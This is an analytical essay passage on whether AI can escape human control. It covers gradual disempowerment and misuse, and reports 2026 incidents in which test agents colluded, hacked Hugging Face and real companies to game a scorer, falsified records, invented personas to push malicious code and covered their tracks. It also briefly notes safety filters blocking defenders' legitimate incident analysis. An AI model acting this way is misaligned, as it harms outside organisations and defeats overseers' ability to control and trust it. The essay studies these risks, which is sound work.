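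Isolation is one of the most basic forms of control, and a leading developer failed at it, so control is harder than the guide suggests. The incident is weaker evidence against the broader thesis, because the models were running with reduced safeguards and better engineering might have contained them. A commentary by the Foundation for American Innovation, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), uses "normal" in a different sense, taken from the sociologist Charles Perrow. He called accidents normal when a system is so complex and tightly connected that careful operators can't prevent them all, which is a reason to doubt that careful operation will be enough to control AI.

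### What if people hand power over?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could do what people now do, institutions would need people less and might gradually stop serving them, even if no AI system was hostile or tried to take over. People could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (quoted by Chin and colleagues).

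A company that replaces employees with cheaper AI can undercut competitors that don't, so even a reluctant employer may have to follow. Most people get their income from wages, and their spending influences what companies produce. Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's output. If AI made output ten times as large while wages fell to 9% of the larger output, workers would earn 50% more in total than before. But companies would have far less reason to care what workers wanted, so workers would lose power in relative terms. If wages fell to 3%, workers would earn half as much as before and lose power in absolute terms too.

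In culture, the incentive is to hold people's attention, because publishers and platforms earn money from whatever people keep watching. AI can cheaply produce songs, news and companionship adapted to each person. People have always passed on some foolish or harmful ideas, but they had to live with the results, which gave them some reason to drop the worst ones. If AI systems create and select much of what circulates, ideas can spread because they hold attention, whether or not they do people any good. This can happen even if everyone freely chooses what to watch, read and listen to.

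States need revenue and security, and rulers who depended on taxes and conscripts had to bargain with the people who supplied them. If a few AI companies paid most of the taxes, and machines did most of the policing and fighting, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. It might also fear falling behind a rival state that automated faster. Changes in one area would make changes in others harder to correct. For example, companies with large profits can lobby against laws that would protect workers, and a government that doesn't need the workers has less reason to resist them.

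Retired people are a counterexample to the simplest version of the argument. They do little paid work, but in many democracies they have a great deal of influence because they vote and own property. Norway earns a large income from oil and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil. So institutions can respond to people whose work they don't need. A defender can answer that states have to enforce voting and property rights, and that their reasons for doing so would weaken over time. That is a serious worry, but nobody has measured how fast those reasons would weaken, and people could use their votes to change course while they still had them.

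This route requires AI that is good and cheap enough to replace most people, which is a demanding condition even though the AI need not be better than the best of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines. If that happens, companies will still need people. Narayanan and Kapoor think inequality and the concentration of power matter more than catastrophic risks if AI is a normal technology, but they consider such harms unlikely to be existential.

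### Losing control when no AI gains it

People can also lose control without anybody else getting it, if control is the ability to set and achieve goals. Chin and colleagues mention a farmer who can't cook and stays hungry despite a great harvest. They list four requirements for being in control:

- The people concerned must be able to set goals, and to change them when circumstances change.
- They need a working control loop, meaning that they can sense what is happening, decide what to do and then intervene.
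- They need "requisite variety", a large enough range and strength of responses to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the parts of a system must fit together.

Suppose a health ministry wants to end an outbreak. If AI-written reports of imaginary cases flood its hotline, it can no longer tell where the disease is. If its planning software was trained only on earlier outbreaks, the software may keep recommending measures that no longer work. If every hospital uses an automated purchasing system to outbid the others for masks, the hospitals work against one another. The ministry could lose control of the outbreak this way even though none of these systems gained any power or was more intelligent than a human clerk.

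Narayanan and Kapoor's chain leaves this route out because the chain depends on the power of AI systems. A society could keep every AI system weak and still lose the ability to achieve what it wanted. But Chin and colleagues also allow for the more hopeful possibility that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. The ministry in the example would be safer, whatever happened to the software, if it kept doctors who could report cases by telephone.

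### Does competition defeat the limits?

Institutional limits work only if organisations keep them when dropping them would be profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that companies often race to cut safety, and cite American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants. They argue that this is an old problem with a known solution, which is to make companies pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a steamboat company saves $10,000 by skipping boiler inspections, and this adds $30,000 to the expected damage from explosions. If the passengers bear the damage, the company gains by skipping inspections, and its rivals have to do the same or charge more. If the law makes the company pay for the damage, it loses $20,000 overall by skipping inspections, so its rivals are no longer under pressure to skip them too.

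Narayanan and Kapoor give self-driving cars as a recent example. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, partly because it lost its licence. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety contributed to success in this industry, which is plausible, though a handful of companies is weak evidence.

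Car crashes are also unusually easy to see and to blame on someone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation worked much less well for social media, where researchers still disagree about which harms the platforms caused. Gradual disempowerment would be more like social media. A company that let AI decide whom to promote would cause no visible accident, and a citizen whose influence fell by a thousandth of a per cent would struggle to sue. Making companies pay for damage can't stop a race when nobody can identify the damage, so competition is more likely to prevail over regulation in this case.

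On competition between countries, Narayanan and Kapoor compare civilian AI with nuclear power. An accident at a power station harms mainly the country that allowed it, so governments had little reason to race towards unsafe reactors, although they did race to build nuclear weapons. The comparison is reasonable for a faulty medical program, but not for an AI system that copies itself onto computers abroad. It also doesn't cover military systems, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* presents the opposing view that profit and the rivalry between the United States and China will quickly overcome the obstacles to AI adoption. I expect safety rules for consumer products to hold up fairly well against this pressure.

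Armed forces are a harder case because they work in secret, no outside regulator can fine them, and a general who insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one who doesn't.

### Does the debate about rogue AI miss the danger?

The scientist Michael Nielsen thinks that both sides focus too much on whether AI will escape control. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the basic danger is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give to whoever used it. That power could be catastrophic in the hands of people or of an AI acting on its own.

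Nielsen's example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 members, some with scientific training, and its leaders had moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. According to a historian he cites, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens and affected thousands. People who want to destroy the world are usually not very competent, and Nielsen worries that AI would supply the competence they lack.

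This argument relies on what Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, that there may be some cheap and easily made technology capable of ending humanity. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one yet, and there may not be any. If there is, science might find it without AI, but AI could find it sooner and make it available to more people. Nielsen assumes superintelligence throughout, but he accepts that his real concern is greater scientific and technological ingenuity. So the argument doesn't require superhuman AI, although weaker systems would presumably speed up the search less.

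Alignment gives limited protection against this danger because people can train it away. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful with pandemic agents. Nielsen argues that alignment work can even increase the risk. He says training from human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become a huge commercial success, which helped start the race towards more powerful systems. He may be right about ChatGPT, but we can't know when the race would otherwise have begun. Alignment also reduces the separate risk that an AI acts against everyone, including its developers.

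Nielsen's policy views are close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. He prefers safety work that builds up governance and defences elsewhere in society to work that makes AI companies more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor also want defences outside the AI system, and argue that controls on dangerous materials and equipment would work against terrorists whether or not they use AI. They disagree with him mainly about how widely powerful AI should spread. They favour making it widely available, cautiously, so that defenders have it and power stays dispersed. Nielsen thinks each additional group with an unrestricted system increases the chance that someone will find a recipe for ruin.

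He describes an additional danger, but it doesn't make a rogue AI any more likely. A cultist who gets what he asks for is using an obedient system, so a pandemic he caused would not be a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The risk of such a pandemic belongs in an estimate of the total danger from AI, but not in an estimate of the danger from misalignment. Some defences could work against both dangers. A laboratory that checks every order for dangerous genetic material would stop the cultist, and it might also stop an AI system that placed the same order for its own reasons.

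## What have AI systems done so far, and what does it show?

Before 2026, people who argued about AI escaping control had to rely mostly on imagined cases and laboratory experiments. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers, and a British government institute caught an agent it was testing trying to trick strangers on the internet. None of these systems was a superintelligence, so the incidents are evidence about how capable an AI must be to cause unauthorised harm.

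### The picture in February 2026

Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities that could help an AI system undermine human control:

- agentic capabilities, which means making plans and carrying them out with various tools, in spite of obstacles;
- deception, or systematically producing false beliefs in others;
- theory of mind, the ability to infer what people believe and want and to predict what they will do;
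- situational awareness, the ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is in a test;
- oversight evasion, or getting round the people and programs that monitor it;
- persuasion;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which means creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself.

They define all seven by what a system does, without assuming it is conscious. Words such as "believed" and "tried" have the same limited sense below.

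Experts don't agree on which combination of these abilities loss of control would require, or how much of each. That would depend on how well the AI's opponents could detect and stop it, and modest abilities might be enough if their defenses were weak.

Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of early 2026 showed early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. Some models scored lower than usual on ability tests when told that a high score would bring restrictions. But they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. On longer tasks, agents lost track of their progress, and no system could combine the abilities for long in the real world.

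By the end of July, agents had evaded oversight outside the laboratory and kept up an attack on a real company for days, so that part of the assessment is out of date. The overall judgement has held up better, because Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and people regained control in that summer's incidents.

### What the tests measure

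METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, which it calls the system's time horizon. Bengio and colleagues report that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Measuring a time horizon requires tasks long enough that the system fails at least half the time, and METR was running short of them.

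A system with a horizon of 16 hours fails half of the tasks that take a person two working days, so a plan that needed five of them to succeed in a row would work about 3% of the time. But failures matter much less when a system can try again. If 700 copies each had an independent 1% chance of finding a way into a network, the chance that at least one would succeed is over 99.9%. That chance would be lower if the copies tended to fail in the same ways. Unreliability therefore protects people mainly where a single failure exposes the system or uses up its only chance.

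The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether agents can carry out a whole attack on a simulated computer network. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of these networks in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no system had completed before, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The tests show that the system could sometimes complete a long attack from start to finish, but not how it would do against a company whose staff noticed and responded.

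The evidence on self-replication is older. In tests that AISI published in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o did well at obtaining computing power but unevenly at the other steps of self-replication. Bengio and colleagues report that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers online. In one laboratory study, though, a model copied files to new servers that researchers had told it were its own code and weights (the numbers that training produces). Both models AISI tested were well behind the best by late 2026, so their failures don't show that newer systems would fail too.

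### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these turned out to be impossible because the flaw could not be exploited. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave one another messages, then a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

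Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and produced the best account of what the agents were doing. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

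The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. They had worked out the correct answers to their tasks within hours, without solving them. But they inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that the automated scorer would also check how they had got each answer, so they tried to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The attack was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, and the agents could have submitted theirs days earlier.

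OpenAI's technical report (2026) says that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took four private code repositories and accessed some internal data. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own network and had full control of a research cluster by 19 July.

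Some of Karnofsky's critics doubted that AI systems would cooperate against people, and the incident is evidence against that view. These agents had different tasks and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, yet one agent handed out work to hundreds of others. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack took off, over 90% soon joined in, even though agents recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. In one case, an agent stopped because it judged the next step unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission.

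But the agents were poorly disciplined. Agents blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Some read the board and refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. They also had an unusually good reason to cooperate, since they were all trying to beat the same scorer. Agents with nothing in common except being AI might not have cooperated.

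The incident is also relevant to the old worry that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek power. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group later. Bales suggests that a system with a limited task, such as his trading program, which advises on one transaction, has no use for the world's resources. These agents also had a limited task, and they still sought far more access than it required. But they had no evident use for that access after the test, so Bales may still be right about anything as ambitious as a takeover.

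About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified actions. All the falsification they noticed was small in scale, and wherever the agents gave a reason, the stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. That is mildly reassuring, although people use the same records to find out what an agent has done.

The investigation had limits. There was so much material that the three researchers left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, though the researchers say nothing important to their conclusions was removed except where they note it. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances, which bears directly on the risk of catastrophe.

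### Who noticed, and what stopped it

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet during training. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier message board, and the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop. After the board's host system failed in early July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing within days, but the leaders of the response did not understand what the messages meant.

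I argued earlier, against those who expect people to ignore warnings, that small incidents are much easier to dismiss than large ones. OpenAI's conduct fits that, since it carried on after the alert in June but changed a great deal after the breach in July. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that she personally sees the incident as a major warning shot that might be the last. It might be, but the signs in May and June were also warnings, and they failed because nobody with authority understood them in time.

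Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, partly thanks to its own AI tools. When its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the intruder's more than 17,000 recorded actions, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. The staff switched to an open model on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defenders benefit from having good AI, and it is some evidence against the view that restricting AI always favours the defence.

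OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different one.

People stopped only part of the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended, including those of every main coordinator that Wijk and colleagues had identified. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face cut off access the next day. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers, so their part in the attack ended when their runs did. A system that could copy itself elsewhere and keep running would not have had this weakness, so the lack of recent results on self-replication is an unfortunate gap.

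### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Those six runs involved three models and affected three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them online.

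In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, before the registry's security removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used the credentials it obtained to go further into that company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

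Anthropic says the models compromised the three organisations with basic techniques, exploiting weaknesses such as poor passwords. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed the breaches until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The earliest breaches happened in April, so Anthropic itself had missed them for about three months.

Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That seems right about how each incident began but too generous about how two of them continued, because a model that sees evidence that its target is real and carries on shares some of the blame. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real in all four of its runs, and it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would not be acceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation,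 partly because the date on the computers was 2026. Only the research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

Mythos 5 also ran into the kind of obstacle that had stopped earlier models in the replication tests. It needed an account with the registry, decided that it needed a phone number to get one, and tried but failed to find the money for the number. It eventually got the account without a phone number. Getting an account is far from renting computers and running itself on them, but the checks only delayed the model.

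### The British institute's 122 runs

On 28 July, staff at AISI noticed unusual data leaving one of their test systems and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI then examined 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations (*Incident Report*, 2026).

In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent files to real people, hoping they would run them. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that human vigilance prevented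 it, not any technical barrier.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind, so these figures don't show that Mythos 5 misbehaves a fifth of the time. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and some faulty instructions led agents to believe wrongly that the task had no solution within the rules. But in some runs agents acted this way even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

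Anthropic found a breach in about one run in 23,500, and AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one in 12. The rates differ largely because the two organizations counted different things and the agents had different amounts of access. Neither figure is an estimate of how often such behavior occurs in routine customer use, such as tidying a spreadsheet.

AISI does not know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Still, AISI's case seems to me more worrying than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's models had been told that everything around them was fake. AISI's agent had real internet access by design, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

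### Incidents in the autumn

Similar behaviour continued after the summer. On 20 October, about 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a mathematics test, according to AndreyEx's Russian-language account, *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. The company Trajectory Labs had asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems and repeatedly told them never to give up. In three hours they sent over 36,000 requests, and some posed as Epoch staff. Epoch gave them a hotline for writing to its staff, and they sent 487 messages. When researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

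This is weak evidence about agents with sensible instructions, since anyone told never to give up on an impossible task might start to behave badly. It is better evidence that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Nigerian Tribune's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists other cases from earlier in the year, including a Gemini model that breached three companies in May and an Anthropic model that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The article gives few details, so I wouldn't put much weight on these cases.

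On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that this was a side effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions. If so, a safety measure may have contributed to the behaviour.

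In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that significant loss of control is already happening, and cites the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Whether he is right depends on the definition. Chin and colleagues say people lose control when they can't reliably achieve their goals, and OpenAI had failed to keep its agents isolated. Stix and colleagues would probably call the incident a deviation, since the known damage seems far below 1.4 billion dollars. A United Nations scientific panel uses the term when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI's staff did not stop the agents for more than a week in July, but mainly because they had not understood what the agents were doing, and they could stop them once they understood.

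Detection therefore matters more than the argument over words. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that people's ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. The summer's incidents support her argument, since AISI took three days to notice, OpenAI took over a week after the breach began, and Anthropic took months.

### The sceptical reading

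Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal argued for calm in November 2026. They have spent much of their careers arguing against predictions of environmental catastrophe, and they admit they are not AI experts. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught, so the models learned to cheat. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets in a badly secured environment, with its usual safeguards off.

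OpenAI's findings largely support this explanation. Complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs for its research model, and the training reinforced it. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But knowing where a behaviour came from is reassuring only if developers can remove the cause. Developers train their products by similar methods, and if they could catch every instance of cheating, these models would not have learned it.

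The two writers also call the idea of misalignment incoherent, because people apply it both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that hacks a website without being asked. This is a fair complaint about loose usage, but it doesn't affect the narrower sense used here, which depends only on what a system's developers and users intended. In that sense, the model that hacks the website is misaligned, while the one that makes the bioweapon is obeying a dangerous user. We can tell that OpenAI did not want its agents inside Hugging Face without settling what humanity as a whole wants.

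Their best argument is that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. The high-profile incidents all happened in training or testing, and they compare these to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype until something fails. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked what its models did.

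A hundredfold reduction does not guarantee safety. If it applied equally to every agent, 700 attackers would become seven, and in July one agent's discovery often helped hundreds of others. The comparison with test flights also has two weaknesses. First, a prototype that crashes in the desert mostly endangers its pilot, whereas an agent that gets online can harm people who have never heard of the test. Second, some of the behaviour began in quite ordinary conditions, without anyone pushing the agent to extremes. In May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent in training tried to break into another system to reach documents it needed for a spreadsheet but couldn't open.

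The security expert Bruce Schneier takes a view between the two sides. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), he calls what the agents did "genie behavior". A genie in a story grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted, and it can do so without malice. This seems the best short description of the incidents. It leaves open how bad the results could be, because that depends on what an agent is asked to do and what it is able to do.

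The incidents show that an AI system can do unauthorised harm, such as breaking into a company against its developer's wishes, without being superhuman. In Anthropic's cases, the systems used techniques that an ordinary criminal would know.

These incidents are much weaker evidence that such systems could kill ten million people. The reported damage was to data, credentials and computers, and nobody is known to have died. Bengio and colleagues say that the danger from a system depends on its access, its permissions and how critical the systems around it are. These agents had a lot of access, but they used it on companies that store datasets and code, which is part of the reason the damage was limited. An agent looking for exam answers has no reason to attack a hospital, and sceptics can fairly say that this kind of misbehaviour will tend to stay close to the task. But people are also beginning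 to give agents tasks in hospitals, banks and power companies, where misbehaviour close to the task could do more harm.

### Could agents take over the internet within a year?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could be able to take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* reports that his warning applied only if companies did not devote more time to safeguards, and that experts do not agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is or when one might happen.

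Amodei was describing what a swarm could do by some time between March and September 2027, not predicting that one would do it. He knows more than almost anyone about what unreleased systems can do. He also runs a company that could gain from rules that slow its rivals, though he was asking for limits on Anthropic too. In his favour, criminals have built botnets of millions of machines with much simpler software, and the July agents found several previously unknown flaws.

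That is still far from his scenario. The agents got into 41 servers at one company, depended on OpenAI's computers to run, and lost their coordinators when their runs ended. To hold the internet, they would have to break into millions of different systems, keep running on hijacked machines, and survive while every large technology company and government tried to remove them. The requirement that control be "persistent" makes this much harder, and there is hardly any public evidence about persistence in the newest systems. Based on the evidence published so far, I think a very damaging attack by that date is believable, but control of the entire internet is not.

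Even if damage of that size happened, it would not by itself be a catastrophe in the sense used here. Stix and colleagues would call it bounded loss of control. Whether ten million people died would depend on how long hospitals, water companies and food suppliers could operate without their computers.

In November, disruptions hit Microsoft, the American aviation regulator, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. The US homeland security secretary said he was 98% certain that the incidents were not cyberattacks, but that a contact in the technology industry suspected a superintelligent AI was responsible. The regulator traced its problem to installing a router, JPMorgan to a software bug and Microsoft to a shortage of network capacity.

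## Who has to prove that the danger is real?

When someone suspected that a superintelligent AI was behind the disruptions of November 2026, that person had the burden of proof. Others could look for a faulty router without first disproving the suspicion. The burden is harder to assign when the claim is about the future. Many sceptics expect people who warn that AI will escape control to prove their claim. But a sceptic who says that AI will stay under control is also making a claim about the future.

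Some of the rules people use to assign the burden of proof were designed for deciding what to do before anyone knows whether a danger is real, not for deciding what to believe about it.

### Where burdens of proof come from

A maxim of Roman law puts the burden of proof on the person who asserts something, not the person who denies it. Modern courts have more specific rules. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while someone suing over a debt usually need only show that the other person probably owes the money. Courts need these rules because they must reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor, and because some mistakes are worse than others. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when guilt is more than 10/11 (about 91%) likely. Jurors who think guilt is 80% likely should then acquit, but they don't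 have to believe that the defendant is innocent. So the criminal standard is mostly a burden in decision, and an acquittal is little guide to what to believe.

In a 1952 discussion of religion, Bertrand Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to see, orbits the sun between Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove this, but that would be no reason to believe it. Similarly, being unable to prove that AI won't escape control is no evidence that it will.

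The example works only because of what we already know about teapots. If someone claimed instead that an undiscovered rock the size of a teapot orbits between Earth and Mars, anyone who knows a little about asteroids would agree at once, even though no telescope could see it either. We ask for proof only of the teapot, because we know that space is full of small rocks and that teapots come from factories on Earth.

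The English logician Richard Whately gave the classic account of presumption in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). A view with a presumption in its favour stands until someone gives a good enough reason against it. Whately thought there was a presumption in favour of existing institutions, so anyone who wants to change them has to argue for the change. He added that a presumption doesn't make a view more probable. In the case of AI, his rule could support either side, depending on what counts as the change. People control their machines today, so the presumption might favour the view that they will continue to. But nobody has ever built a machine that outthinks all of us, so the presumption might equally count against anyone who proposes to build one.

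The philosopher Douglas Walton argued that the burden of proof depends on what kind of conversation people are having. If one person defends a claim and the other only doubts it, only the first has anything to prove, but if they defend opposite claims, both do. Someone who says "I'm not convinced that AI will escape control" therefore doesn't have to give an argument, while someone who says that the risk is negligible does. Sceptics often slide from the first position to the second, treating an unproven risk as if it were zero. People who warn about AI make the same mistake when they go from "nobody has shown that this is safe" to "this will kill us".

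### The sceptics' case

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that develops the sceptical position systematically, so it analysed arguments from the popular media. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and one of the best-known sceptics, published a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen Horowitz), in June 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*). He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He complains that the main answer he gets is that nobody can prove it won't happen.

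Andreessen made a similar argument on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break arguments from the podcast into separate premises. A revised version of their study, from September 2026, sets out Andreessen's argument roughly as follows:

- Arguments for existential risk from AI have no testable hypothesis or predictive model, and nothing could falsify them.
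- Claims of that kind are religious speculation, not science.
- Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.
- The claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary (implied).
- The arguments contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI that is capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that bugs or blind rule-following would derail it.
- An argument that contradicts itself cannot be sound (implied).

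Andreessen concludes that the fear is unfounded speculation. The language models added the implied premises to complete the argument, so he might not accept how those premises are worded.

The charge of contradiction is the weakest part. A system can be very capable in some ways and foolish in others, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were. They found previously unknown software flaws and used them to get around a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't perform.

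The demand for testable predictions is much stronger. Anyone can invent a disaster that nobody can check until it is too late, and many of these predictions conflict. One person might predict that humanity will die out unless it builds superintelligence, and another that it will die out if it does. Someone who believed every prediction they couldn't refute would have to believe both. People who predict the end of the world can also go on for decades without being corrected, unlike forecasters whose predictions are tested every month.

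Sceptics can also point to failed predictions. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but farmers grew far more food than he expected. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, then released it about nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of any. They can reasonably say that intelligent people have often made detailed, convincing arguments for disasters that never came, so a convincing argument isn't enough to prove that a danger is real.

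This record is good evidence about the people who raise alarms but weaker evidence about the danger. Suppose ten lorries cross an old bridge, each heavier than the last, and each time someone predicts that the bridge will collapse. After ten safe crossings that person has lost credibility, but the eleventh lorry may still be too heavy. The record also can't include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down. This second point doesn't apply to lesser catastrophes, which leave survivors to record them.

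In a later essay, the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen argues from technology's past successes, such as overcoming starvation with the Green Revolution and cold with indoor heating. Burton, in *Marc Andreessen's Turkey-Optimist Manifesto*, replies that he reasons like a turkey. In the usual version of that story, the turkey trusts the farmer because he feeds it every morning, until the day he kills it. The story shows that a good record can end, but that is true of every record, including bread's record of nourishing us. The turkey's mistake was not knowing why farmers keep turkeys, which would have given it a reason to expect its death. To use the story against Andreessen, one needs a similar reason to think that AI will break the pattern.

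The pattern is also less consistent than he suggests. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century, most of them after machines had made cigarettes cheap, and manufacturers spent decades insisting that nobody had proved the harm. The deaths were ten times Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe, although no machine had escaped anyone's control.

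### Häggström and the swans

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström answered the demand for proof six years before Andreessen's essay, in a blog post called *Vulgopopperianism* (2017). The name refers to Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. In a famous example, a single black swan would refute the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans would prove it. So it seems reasonable to believe that all swans are white until someone produces one that isn't.

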